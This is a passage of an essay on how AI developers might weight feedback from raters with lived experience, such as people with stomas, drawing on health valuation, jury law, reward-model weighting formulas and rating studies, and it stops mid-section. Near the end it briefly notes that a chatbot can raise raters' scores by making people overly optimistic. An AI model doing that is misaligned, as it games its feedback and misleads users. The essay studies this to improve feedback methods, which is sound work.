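Something similar could happen with AI feedback. If raters with stomas truthfully report that life with one is good, a developer might train its chatbot to dismiss a new patient's wish to avoid surgery, although the raters never suggested that. Because a developer can use a group's accurate testimony in ways its members would oppose, they have reason to want both a chance to testify and a say in how the developer uses their testimony.

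### Informing the public before it judges

The 1996 panel wanted values from a representative sample of "fully informed members of the community", but most surveys give respondents only brief descriptions of health states. In *Should patients have a greater role in valuing health states?*, Brazier, Akehurst and colleagues call the choice of whose values to use "ultimately a normative one", but see a case for telling the public more about what patients experience, including how they adapt. Under this compromise, the public would keep the right to decide but would draw on patients' knowledge.

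Researchers have tried several ways of helping people understand a health state before they value it. Brazier and colleagues describe a review of 14 studies published by 2009. Seven gave respondents fuller descriptions, often with recordings or videos, and two simulated symptoms. Three used exercises to make people think about adaptation, and two gave them time to reflect and discuss. In a later study, members of the public valued three states of rheumatoid arthritis, listened to recordings of patients explaining how they had adapted, and valued the states again. Their valuations rose, and younger and healthier people were more likely to increase their valuations.

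Discussion without patients' accounts seems to change people's values less. In one study, 15 members of the public valued 41 health states five times over six months, with a group discussion after each round. They found the discussions reassuring, but their values didn't change significantly. A study of 15 people could easily miss a modest effect, so this is only weak evidence that the content of patients' accounts matters more than the chance to reflect.

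It is harder to show that the public's new values are better. Informed respondents move closer to patients' values, but counting that as success assumes that patients are right. A moving recording might also persuade people without informing them. The choice of recordings matters too, because patients who talk about adapting are presumably those who managed to. A fairer exercise would include a patient who never adapted and test whether respondents could afterwards answer factual questions about the condition.

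Informing the public also has a practical advantage over relying on patients' own values. The current version of the standard questionnaire distinguishes 3,125 health states, and Brazier and colleagues estimate that over 90% of them each occur in at most 0.02% of the population. Researchers would have to screen about a million people to find 200 in one such state. A member of the public can value ten rare states in one interview without having been in any of them.

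With chatbots, this would mean showing all hundred raters accounts from people who are glad of their stomas and people who are not, before they choose between answers A and B. The five raters with stomas would then influence the result through what they told the others, and each of their votes would still count once.

### Patient experts who don't vote

NICE separates knowledge from the right to decide when its committees appraise a medicine. It invites patient experts, who have the condition or care for someone who does, to submit written statements and answer the committee's questions. These experts are not committee members and do not vote. The committee's lay members do take part in the decision, though they need not have any experience of the condition. Germany's Federal Joint Committee, which decides what public health insurance covers, also lets patient representatives join its discussions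 and put forward proposals but gives them no vote.

One vote on a large committee would seldom change the result. A patient who can interrupt when the committee assumes that a weekly injection is no trouble may have more influence than one who votes and says nothing. But a committee can listen to a patient and then ignore what she said. NICE provides some protection against this by publishing its reasoning and allowing patient organisations that took part to appeal. These rights reflect the fact that patients are affected by the decision as well as knowledgeable about it. An AI developer that asks people with lived experience for advice gives them much less in return if it doesn't explain what it did with the advice or let them challenge the result.

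### When experience might disqualify a juror

Courts sometimes treat relevant experience as a possible source of bias. In December 2021 a New York jury convicted Ghislaine Maxwell of helping the financier Jeffrey Epstein sexually abuse teenage girls. One juror, known in court as Juror 50, then told journalists he had been sexually abused as a child. He said he had told the other jurors about it when they discussed whether the women who testified could be remembering accurately. On a questionnaire before the trial, he had ticked "no" when asked whether he, a relative or a friend had ever been a victim of sexual harassment, abuse or assault.

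Maxwell asked for a new trial. Under American law, she had to show that the juror had answered an important question dishonestly, and that a truthful answer would have been a valid reason to exclude him. Judge Alison Nathan questioned him in March 2022, and he said he had rushed through the form and made a mistake. She believed him. She found that he was not biased and that she would not have excluded him if he had answered correctly, so she refused a new trial. An appeals court upheld her decision in September 2024. The court noted that Maxwell's lawyers had not challenged other jurors who did disclose experiences of abuse, assault or harassment.

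So the court treated his experience as a reason to ask more questions, not as proof that he couldn't be fair. That is very different from giving him special weight. A juror who knows something about how abuse victims remember has one vote out of twelve, like every other juror.

The case also shows why courts usually separate people who supply knowledge from people who decide. The defence called a psychologist, Elizabeth Loftus, to testify about how memory can go wrong, and the prosecution could cross-examine her in front of the jury. Juror 50 may well have been right about memory, and his account may have kept the other jurors from making a mistake. But he gave it in private, where nobody could cross-examine him and Maxwell's lawyers could not reply.

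A developer may reasonably want more people with relevant experience on a panel of raters than a court would want on a jury, because no defendant's freedom depends on the raters being impartial. But it could still ask every rater the same questions, as courts do with jurors. A rater whose own stoma operation went badly might be unable to judge an answer meant for someone else, and so might a rater who has never had a stoma and finds the idea disgusting. If the developer checks only the first rater for bias, it is assuming that people without experience are neutral.

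## Ways to give some raters more weight

A developer that has checked every rater for bias still has to decide how much each one's judgement should count. It can give some raters more weight at several points in training or testing, but each way of doing so corrects one kind of error and risks another.

| Form of weight | Where it enters | Error it corrects | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive pool | Recruiting raters | Uninformed majorities | A bias that all insiders share |
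| Quota | Recruiting raters | Nobody with experience takes part | A few people stand in for everyone |
| Numerical weight | The reward model's loss | Insiders are too few to matter | One person's mistake counts many times |
| Veto | Approving an answer or a model | Serious faults that most raters miss | Good answers blocked |
| Writing the rubric | The scoring standard | Marks for the wrong qualities | One author's priorities in every score |
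| Choosing test cases | Testing | Failures nobody thought to look for | Tests that fit only the choosers' own troubles |
| Testimony | Before other raters judge | Ignorance that an explanation can cure | Everyone swayed by the same story |

Numerical weight is the easiest to describe exactly. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the following total, called the loss, as small as possible:

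loss = −Σ wᵢ ln σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

Each term represents one rater's choice, and wᵢ is its weight, normally 1. In the invented vote about the stoma, equal weights put answer A 0.28 points ahead. If each of the five insiders counts four times, B leads by 0.02. If each counts forty times, B leads by 1.43, and the reward model predicts that raters will choose B 81% of the time. With an exclusive pool of the five insiders, who all chose B, a bigger lead for B always fits the votes better, so training will keep widening it until something else stops it.

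Large weights also make the result depend on very few people. If raters' errors are independent and equally large, a weighted panel is as precise as an unweighted one of this size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Counting each of the five insiders four times reduces the hundred raters to the equivalent of 76 equally weighted raters, and counting each forty times reduces the number to about 11.

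A veto suits faults that are rare and serious. Suppose five people with stomas independently review every answer, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a dangerous mistake about skin care. If any one of them can block an answer, they will catch 97% of these mistakes. But if each also objects to 10% of good answers, they will block 41% of the good answers. Requiring two objections reduces that to 8% and still catches 81% of the dangerous mistakes.

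Who holds a veto may matter more than whether anyone has one. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, modelled three job interviewers who either averaged their scores or each held a veto. The more alike the interviewers' biases were, the more an applicant's chances depended on which employer they met. Using vetoes instead of averaging made little difference to this effect.

When the principles in a rubric conflict, the people who wrote it lose some of their influence to the raters who apply it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tired user who asks for health advice. A rater might care most about accuracy, about referring the user to an expert, or about reducing anxiety, and each priority favours a different reply. If people with stomas write "mention leaks" and "don't frighten new patients", a rater who has never had a stoma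 will decide how much to say about leaks. The patients could keep more control by ranking their principles and marking some sample answers themselves.

### How much a better judge should count

Some questions have a right answer, such as whether people can usually swim with a stoma. If a developer knows how often each rater is right about such questions, it can calculate the best weights. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, describe the rule, which Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. A rater who has probability p of being right should get the weight

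ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to pick an answer if it is right as if it is wrong, so her vote multiplies the odds that the answer is right by four. If votes are independent, their multipliers can be multiplied together, and taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Her weight is therefore ln 4, or 1.39. A rater who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who does no better than a coin flip gets zero.

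The better rater counts about 3.4 times as much as the other, so four of the weaker raters can outvote her. That is a smaller advantage than it may sound. Suppose the insiders in the stoma vote are right 80% of the time and the outsiders 60%:

A: 57 × 0.405 = 23.1

B: 38 × 0.405 + 5 × 1.386 = 22.3

Answer A still wins, even though all five insiders, who are the better judges, chose B. B would win if the insiders were right 83% of the time instead of 80%, but no developer could measure five people's accuracy closely enough to tell those rates apart.

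The rule assumes that raters err independently, that both answers were equally likely to be right before anyone voted, and that the developer knows p. Berend and Kontorovich show that when the developer has to estimate p from past performance, no rule is best for every set of true values. A rater who gets five out of five test questions right has an estimated p of 100%, which would give her infinite weight. For short records, they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated p minus one half. This weight can't exceed 0.5, so the developer can't take full advantage of a single outstanding rater.

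One weight per person may also be too crude. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares how reliably single raters scored several qualities of a text. Reliability for consistency ratings was 0.90 among experts and 0.50 among crowd workers, while for relevance ratings it was 0.45 and 0.48. By the averaging formula used earlier for psychiatrists, matching one expert would take about nine crowd workers on consistency but only one on relevance. These figures measure agreement between raters, not accuracy, but they are a reason to set weights separately for each question. A person with a stoma might get a high weight on whether an answer describes daily life with one correctly and an ordinary weight on whether it is well organised.

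### When raters make the same mistake

Raters who have learned about stomas from the same films may all be wrong in the same way. The correlation between two raters' errors, ρ, is 0 if one person's error is no guide to another's and 1 if everyone makes exactly the same errors. A panel of k raters then carries the information of this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2 between raters, 100 raters are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones. Adding more raters of the same kind can never raise that number above 5, which is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low". Secret voting doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never influence each other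 can still share evidence, concepts and distractions that push their votes the same way.

A large panel can also look more trustworthy than it is. Arbuzov gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts random error to 29% of a single evaluator's, so the scores look steady, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

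The clearest measurements come from AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the nine models provided as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same quality. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.206 among ten other AI judges, which makes the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

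People seem less alike. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. With those correlations, 100 people would be worth between 6 and 11. The estimate treats annotators as interchangeable and is based on short language puzzles, so people who share a dread of stomas could easily be more alike than these annotators.

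Correlated error can justify giving insiders more weight even if no insider is a better judge than any outsider. If the 95 outsiders' errors correlate at 0.2, they count as 4.8 independent raters. Five insiders with independent errors count as 5, so each deserves about twenty times the weight of an outsider. But if the five come from the same support group and their errors correlate at 0.5, they count as only 1.7.

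Testimony can make this problem worse. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, discussion usually makes individuals better judges but also makes their judgements less independent. If all 95 outsiders watch the same woman describe her stoma, they learn something, but any peculiarity of her story affects all 95 votes. Showing different raters different accounts would avoid some of this.

Clever weighting can't make up for a panel's lack of independence. When Kohli weighted the AI judges by their accuracy, the panel's score on the main dataset rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. Another standard method infers each judge's accuracy from how the judges agree with one another, without knowing the right answers. It scored 70.7% on the same dataset, though it did slightly better than a simple majority on a different one. Such a method would be particularly risky for the stoma vote. The majority chose A,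 so the method would rate all five insiders as poor judges and reduce their influence.

### Combining two panels

Biases within each group suggest treating experienced people and the public as two panels. Suppose each panel estimates the value of life with a stoma, and the developer gives the experienced panel's average the weight w and the public's the weight 1 − w. Let E and P be the panels' mean squared errors, meaning the average of their squared distances from the true value. If their errors are independent and centred on zero, the combined estimate has a mean squared error of

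w²E + (1 − w)²P

This is smallest where its derivative, 2wE − 2(1 − w)P, equals zero, so

w = P / (E + P)

If the typical bias is 0.1 for experienced people and 0.2 for the public, and both panels are large enough that chance error is negligible, E is 0.01 and P is 0.04. The experienced panel should therefore get 0.04 / 0.05, or 80% of the weight.

The experienced panel doesn't get 100% of the weight because the public's errors are independent, and some will cancel the panel's. The benefit is small. The typical error falls from 0.100 with the experienced panel alone to 0.089 with the best mixture. An equal split would be worse than leaving the public out, with a typical error of 0.112.

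Small panels add random error. If individual answers vary around their group's average by about 0.3, a panel of n people has a mean squared error of

bias² + 0.3² / n

With five insiders and 95 outsiders, the best combined weight for the insiders falls from 80% to 59%, though each insider still counts about 28 times as much as each outsider. With 50 insiders, their combined weight would be 78%, so a developer that wants to rely on experienced people should first find more of them.

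The formula depends heavily on assuming that the two biases are independent. If they tend to go in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the experienced panel is exactly 100%, because the public's ratings add nothing that could correct it. If they tend to go in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.5, the best weight falls to 71%. Opposite errors are plausible for stomas, since patients may be too reconciled to them and the public too frightened of them. A developer that knew the direction of a bias should subtract it before combining the panels, but as the research on pain showed, experience doesn't always shift values in the same direction.

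Nobody knows the true biases either. In the colostomy survey, current patients gave a value of 0.84 and the public gave 0.63. Giving patients 80% of the weight produces 0.80, which makes surgery look worthwhile to a woman who values her present life at 0.7. If patients have the larger bias, the weights swap and the result is 0.67, which makes surgery look like a mistake. The gap between the panels would be the same size in either case, so the developer needs outside evidence, such as the dialysis patients' mood records, to tell which group is more biased.

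### Questions with no right answer

All these formulas assume that the question has a right answer. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* calls this the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems, which are closely related to the log-odds rule. How often a bag leaks is a matter of fact, but whether answer B is better may depend on how much privacy matters compared with freedom from pain. If that has no right answer, p measures nothing and there is no correct value from which to measure bias.

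According to the encyclopedia, a standard that people have agreed on before the vote would be enough, and it needn't be a moral truth independent of human beings. The encyclopedia also suggests that the real problem is often an ambiguous question. Raters asked to choose the "better" answer may be judging kindness, accuracy or the wisdom of surgery. A developer could instead ask which answer would help this woman decide, given what she has said matters to her. She could then tell the raters if they were wrong.

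But somebody has to choose the standard, and that choice can determine who counts as accurate. Insiders will probably do well if the test is whether patients approve of the advice two years after surgery, partly because insiders share the values that surgery tends to produce. They may do worse if the test is whether people who are still deciding feel that the chatbot took their fears seriously. The log-odds rule can turn either set of results into precise weights, but it can't be used to choose between the tests.

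Excluding some raters may also be unfair when nobody knows who the better judges are. The philosopher David Estlund, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, argues that people excluded from a decision can reasonably object unless others can establish their incompetence beyond reasonable doubt. He was writing about democracy, where the excluded have to live under the result. His objection also applies to a pool made up only of stoma patients, because it leaves out everyone who is still deciding whether to have a stoma.

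### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can model raters separately instead of merging their judgements into one score. In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and his co-authors proposed "jury learning", in which a model learns to predict how each rater would judge an item. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, and the system predicts its verdict. They developed it to detect abusive comments online, where a developer might want more jurors from the groups that suffer most of the abuse.

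Reserving seats on a small jury can have a large effect. Suppose 40% of outsiders prefer answer B, as in the stoma vote. A jury of twelve random outsiders has a 16% chance of a majority for B. If three of the twelve seats go to people with stomas, all of whom choose B, the chance rises to 52%. The developer must defend reserving three seats, but at least it has stated the number openly. A company that hires whoever is available is also choosing a jury, usually without anyone being able to see its makeup.

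Predicting how individual jurors will judge is harder than counting them. A model trained on a few hundred judgements from people with stomas may learn what they tend to say and predict the same for every new juror who has a stoma. It would then miss the differences between someone who had emergency surgery and someone who had planned hers.

Another approach gives each rater a separate term for bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add one to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. The developer names a feature of answers, such as length, and training estimates how strongly each rater favours it. Suppose the feature is advising delay, which answer A does and answer B does not. The probability that rater k prefers A becomes

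σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) + θₖ)

where θₖ is that rater's bias towards such advice. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can reveal how raters' biases differ, provided their comparisons overlap enough, but not the level they share. If outsiders favour A by 60 to 40 and a larger panel of insiders favours B by 80 to 20, their biases differ by 1.79. The same votes fit a world in which A is better and insiders are biased against it, and one in which B is better and outsiders are biased against that. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice a normative one. By default, their method leaves the chatbot showing the feature about as often as it did before this training, so a developer that makes no choice may keep whatever tendency to advise delay the chatbot already had.

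Both approaches need datasets that keep each person's judgement. Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting raters by quota from a defined population and using their backgrounds to correct for groups that remain under-represented. They also want developers to collect ratings and written evaluations as well as choices between two answers. When only one decision is possible, they suggest following courts, which issue one ruling but publish the dissenting judges' opinions. A developer could approve an answer and record why some reviewers objected, so that whoever later revises the rubric can reconsider the decision.

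Preserving votes doesn't help if the answers on offer are all alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about everyday chatbot requests. They found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers from 21 AI models. When a model answered the same request four separate times, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

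They used that method to build a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. It includes at least ten people's judgements on each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, and 44% of the judgements come with an explanation. The raters were balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but that doesn't ensure that anyone judging an answer about stomas has one. The similarity found between answers also limits what extra weight can do. If every draft treats a stoma as a tragedy, giving insiders forty times the weight only helps them pick the least gloomy draft. Insiders may have more influence if they write some of the answers.

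Preserving raters' disagreements has a limit, because the chatbot still has to reply. It can tell the woman with Crohn's disease that people with stomas tend to see them differently from people who are afraid of needing one, and explain why. But it shouldn't offer a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him a balanced summary of opinions on whether they are.

### Proving experience without exposing it

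Paying raters more for a rare experience encourages others to claim they have had it. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 raters have a stoma, and 1% of the others say they have one because the work pays better. About 120 people will then claim to have a stoma, but only one in six will have one. If the developer adds a short test that 90% of real patients and 10% of impostors pass, 18 patients and about 10 impostors will remain. Impostors can also ask a chatbot for help with the test. It is safer to ask all raters about a long list of experiences without telling them which one qualifies.

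Demanding medical records would stop most false claims, but it would also give an AI company private information and drive away people with good reason to keep their history quiet. A clinic could instead send its patients a single-use code. The developer would learn only that the person holding the code qualifies, and the clinic would not see the ratings. This works for people with stomas, but not for people who have left a church or who recovered from a delusion without seeing a doctor. For them, a developer might rely on a conversation with someone who has been through the same thing, though the interviewer may turn away people whose story differs from her own.

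Raters can lose their privacy when data about them is published. Researchers need each rater's judgements and background to check for bias, but a record of a 34-year-old former nun with a stoma may identify her even without her name. The developer can publish only broad categories, replace names with codes, and restrict the rest to approved researchers. It can safely release less detail about small groups, because their members are easier to identify.

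Ways of giving raters more weight also differ in how much work they require from the raters. If 1,000 questions each need five ratings from people with stomas, and the developer has found 20 such people, each person must give 250 ratings, which takes more than twelve hours at three minutes per rating. Writing a rubric or recording an interview draws on the same knowledge but only has to be done once. The difference matters most when the work is painful. Someone who was suicidal last year may be willing to spend an hour explaining which replies made her close the chat, but not to read 250 conversations about suicide.

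A rater should know beforehand what she will read, and be able to skip items or stop without losing pay. Paying by the hour is better than paying by the item, which rewards rushing and penalises anyone who needs a break. The developer should also pay for the time advisers spend preparing. Unpaid panels tend to consist of people who can afford to volunteer, while very high pay makes false claims more tempting and may keep people working when they ought to stop.

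Small groups remain a problem even when recruitment goes well. Robbins (2017) points out in *Blending of Probability and Convenience Samples* that there is usually no complete list of a rare group's members, and that standing survey panels contain too few of them. Researchers can add volunteers to a small random sample, as *Blending of Probability and Non-Probability Samples* (2019) does for caregivers of service members and veterans. They can then use the random sample to measure how far the volunteers differ from the whole group.

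Suppose 40 patients drawn at random from clinic lists value life with a stoma at 0.75, and 400 volunteers from support groups value it at 0.85, an apparent bias of 0.10 among the volunteers. If individual answers again vary by about 0.3, the two-panel formula gives the volunteers 18% of the weight and the random patients 82%, for a combined value of 0.77. Elliott and Haviland (2007), in *Use of a web-based convenience sample to supplement a probability sample*, found such a mixture worthwhile only under certain conditions. With 40 random patients, the measured bias is uncertain by about 0.05, so a developer who can afford more raters should usually add them to the random sample.

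## Experiments that bring experience into AI feedback

Giving experienced raters extra weight changes an AI system only if they judge its answers differently than other people do. Two research teams have looked for such differences by showing the same offensive comments to members of the targeted group and to people outside it.

### Raters from the group under attack

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues recruited three pools of American raters: African American people, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments, a third of which mentioned African Americans and another third LGBTQ people. The raters marked whether a comment was toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion, and whether it contained insults, threats, swearing or attacks on someone's identity.

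The differences were small, and their direction varied. The general pool's odds of calling a comment a threat were 29% lower than the African American pool's, but its odds of calling one an insult were 7% higher. On toxicity, its odds were 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and about the same as the African American pool's.

Averages can hide disagreement about particular comments. Each specialised pool differed from the general pool by at least one point, on a four-point scale, for about 12% of comments. Of the comments with these gaps, 71% mentioned identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly. But any two groups of five raters will sometimes differ by a point, especially on contentious subjects, and comparing the general pool with a second general pool would have shown how often. The hiring process may also have made the pools more alike. A contractor tested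 candidates on practice questions and chose those whose answers best matched the expected ones, so people with unusual views of toxicity were less likely to be hired.

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, found a larger gap. They collected 175 comments that were prejudiced against disabled people and 25 that were not, and had 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people rate the toxicity of up to ten comments each. Disabled raters gave the prejudiced comments an average of 7.07 out of 10, and non-disabled raters gave them 6.01. The averages for the other 25 comments were 2.55 and 2.44, so the disabled raters weren't just harsher about everything.

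This comparison is partly circular because the researchers found many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had called something ableist. It isn't surprising that other disabled people agreed. Still, the result shows that the people who complained were not unusually sensitive. A developer who wants to know how disabled users will take an answer would learn things from disabled raters that other raters tend to miss.

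Disabled people also disagree with each other. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), 110 disabled people marked ableist phrases in short AI-written stories about characters with disabilities similar to their own. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement ranged from 0.18 for stories about reduced mobility to 0.40 for stories about learning disabilities. They seem to have agreed no more than the psychiatrists did about chatbot answers, although the two studies measured agreement differently.

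The researchers then merged these notes into one critique per story and had the AI model GPT-4o write another. A separate group of 106 disabled people judged both critiques, believing that AI had written both. They agreed with the two about equally often, but 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's and 23.4% preferred the one based on disabled people's notes. This doesn't mean that AI can replace disabled raters, because the researchers had told the annotators to write like a spell checker and leave out personal examples, which removed much of what their experience might have added. GPT-4o had drafted the merged critiques too, though the researchers edited them line by line. The study also had no non-disabled annotators, so it can't show whether being disabled made someone better at the task.

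All three studies examine membership in a group rather than a change in values. Becoming disabled can change what a person cares about, but both ableism studies grouped people by type of disability, not by whether they were born with it. Their results would be more relevant to value change if they had compared, for example, people who went blind as adults with people born blind.

### A conversation before rating

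A rater may have relevant experience but not think of it while working through a list of posts. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested whether a short conversation could bring it to mind. They used 30 invented social media posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality, all deliberately ambiguous, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, and each person rated the harm of the ten posts on one subject on a five-point scale, for a total of 1,040 ratings. The raters also explained each rating and scored how relevant the post felt to their own identity or experience.

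Half the study's raters had relevant experience, according to the recruitment website's records. Within each half, some raters went through a procedure called AXLE before rating posts, while the others started rating right away. In AXLE, raters read about a local dispute, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants, and a chatbot asked them up to five questions about how it related to their own lives. An AI model then turned their answers into a short first-person story, which stayed available on screen while they worked.

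| | Recruited for experience | Recruited for lack of it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had the conversation | 30 | 30 |
| Average harm rating | 3.16 | 3.08 |
| Average relevance to self | 3.51 | 3.19 |
| Raters who did not | 22 | 22 |
| Average harm rating | 2.88 | 2.68 |
| Average relevance to self | 3.20 | 2.68 |

Raters recruited for their experience found the posts more relevant to themselves, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from the others'. If recruitment had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur 61% of the time (p = .61). The conversation had a clearer effect. It raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 (p = .029), and the share of posts that raters called clearly harmful rose from 9.5% to 17.3%.

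The study is too small to rule out a benefit from recruiting experienced people. The two recruitment groups differed by about 0.13 points. If raters vary as much as the study's other results imply, the true difference could be from about −0.2 to 0.4, and the top of that range is larger than the effect of the conversation.

The conversation raised harm ratings by 0.40 points among people recruited for their lack of experience and by 0.28 among the rest. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the raters' written explanations make it more believable. In a sample of 240 explanations, people without the relevant experience drew on their own lives 10% of the time without the conversation and 48% with it. For the experienced group, the figures were 37% and 57%. Raters often drew on experience other than the kind the researchers had screened for. Heterosexual men judging posts about gender,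 for example, wrote about class and where they grew up.

The screening was crude. For posts about gender and sexuality, it counted all women and anyone who wasn't heterosexual as experienced, whatever the post was about. The religion screen classed 12 raters as inexperienced, but five of them said they had direct personal experience of the subject. Errors like these would hide a real effect of experience, so the finding about recruitment may reflect the screening more than the raters' experience.

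Raters may also have guessed what the researchers hoped for. If someone has just spent ten minutes discussing prejudice with a chatbot, she may feel that she ought to find some in the posts. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but point out that the conversation also increased disagreement, whereas pressure to give an expected answer should reduce it. They measured disagreement about each post by its entropy:

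entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of raters who chose label i, out of five labels. Entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same label and 2.32 if they split evenly. The conversation raised the average entropy from 1.88 to 2.05.

This reply is weakest for posts about religion, where it is most needed. The average harm rating for those posts rose sharply, from 2.53 to 3.33, but disagreement stayed about the same, as one would expect if raters had picked up a hint. On posts about gender, disagreement rose and the average barely moved. Another measure of agreement fell for religion and gender but rose slightly for immigration, which had more than half the raters. The conversation evidently had some effect, but the reply doesn't rule out that part of the rise in harm ratings came from raters trying to please.

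The AI-written stories are another weak point. Five of the 12 that the researchers checked against the conversations contained something the rater had not said, so some raters may have been reminded of a life slightly different from their own. Two of these 12 raters ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. A higher harm rating is also not necessarily a better one, because the posts had no right answer to check against.

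The study has little direct connection to value change. Moving to another country can change what a person cares about, but the immigration screen recorded only that a rater had moved. The method might still be useful with people whose values have changed. A chatbot could ask a woman with a stoma what she feared before the operation, then show her the answer while she rates advice for someone who is still afraid. This might partly restore her earlier outlook, though it would rely on her memory. The same questions might remind raters who have never had a stoma of a similar experience, such as a week with a catheter, but might also make them too confident that it was similar enough.

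### Judging which values are wiser

A developer could hope that good judgement will win support whoever it comes from, instead of deciding in advance who has relevant experience. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with 500 Americans who matched the population by age, sex and politics. Participants chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from the parent of a boy who wouldn't do his homework, and the third was a question about what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

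Participants then discussed with GPT-4 what a good reply should take into account. The model prompted them to move from slogans to what they had paid attention to in real decisions, and summarised the result on a "values card". A card about honesty, for instance, might include an instruction to look for ways the chatbot's words could mislead. Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a card. The researchers merged cards that meant the same thing, which left 85 values.

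Next, participants read stories in which an invented person moved from one value to another, and decided whether that person had become wiser. The person counted as wiser if the new value clarified what had really mattered about the old one, or balanced it with something else that mattered. Where most participants agreed that a move had made the person wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They call the resulting network a moral graph.

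They ranked the values with PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed for web pages. In its simplest form, the score of a value v is

score(v) = (1 − d) + d × Σ [score(u) / number of arrows leaving u]

The sum covers every value u with an arrow to v, and d is usually 0.85. Suppose that three minor values each have one arrow to value A, and A has one arrow to value D. The minor values have no arrows pointing to them, so they score 0.15 each. A scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.53, and D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53 = 0.60. D ranks first, even though only one arrow points to it and three point to A, because A's score counts toward D's. A value that few people think of can therefore rank first if people who encounter it think it improves on a popular one.

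To see whether this favoured experience, the researchers looked at conversations about abortion. An AI model found 60 in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These participants stated the value "Informed Autonomy" most often. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes.

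This result rests on one value and one request, though it is appealing because experienced people seem to have gained influence without anyone giving them extra votes. Only 22% of the 60 conversations, or about 13 people, produced Informed Autonomy, and the conversations covered 20 different values. Some of those people may never have considered an abortion. To show that the ranking favours experience, the researchers would need to find that values from experienced people generally rise further than equally popular values from others.

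The stories are a more serious problem. GPT-4 wrote them so that each move would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants may have been responding to good storytelling. A simple check would be to write one story for each move and another for its reverse, then see whether readers approved of whichever move they read about. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise the risk and suggest replacing the stories with real ones from participants' conversations. For stoma surgery, patients could describe how their priorities changed, and people who had never had a stoma could judge whether each patient had learned something.

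Of these experiments, this one comes closest to value change, because participants judged moves from one value to another. But its definition of wisdom covers only some changes. The researchers distinguish gains in wisdom from "shifts in focus", in which a person decides that something fundamentally different matters. If a woman comes to care less about privacy and more about days out with her children, her new priority neither clarifies nor balances the old one. Her change would be a shift in focus, so the graph would have no arrow for it. The method therefore can't be used to judge many of the changes that make premise 5 difficult.

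One participant's values had changed. She began by calling abortion murder, then mentioned that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She had since "matured" in her faith and no longer considered herself pro-choice. Her card, "Religious Adherence", was an instruction for the chatbot to help users follow their religious beliefs. The card had no place for how her values had changed, so an AI system trained on it would learn only her present value. Her experience also led her away from the value that the researchers treated as typical of experienced people.

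Participants liked the process, and 89% thought their own value's position in the graph was fair. But the study stopped before training a chatbot. The researchers were fine-tuning a model on a larger graph when they wrote the paper, and did not yet know whether people would prefer it. AXLE's 2026 interview resembles theirs, but AXLE keeps raters' judgements separate instead of combining them into a ranking. Neither study has shown that interviewing people leads to a chatbot that gives better advice.

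### Rating advice after seeing how it turned out

Raters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so their scores depend partly on what they expect to happen. A chatbot can raise those scores by making people too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they score the advice. After the conversation, a user, or an AI model playing the user, makes a decision. Another AI model then simulates the consequences without seeing what the chatbot said.

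The two kinds of feedback can be written as

immediate score = Σ (probability the rater expects × value of the outcome)

hindsight score = Σ (probability in the simulation × value of the outcome)

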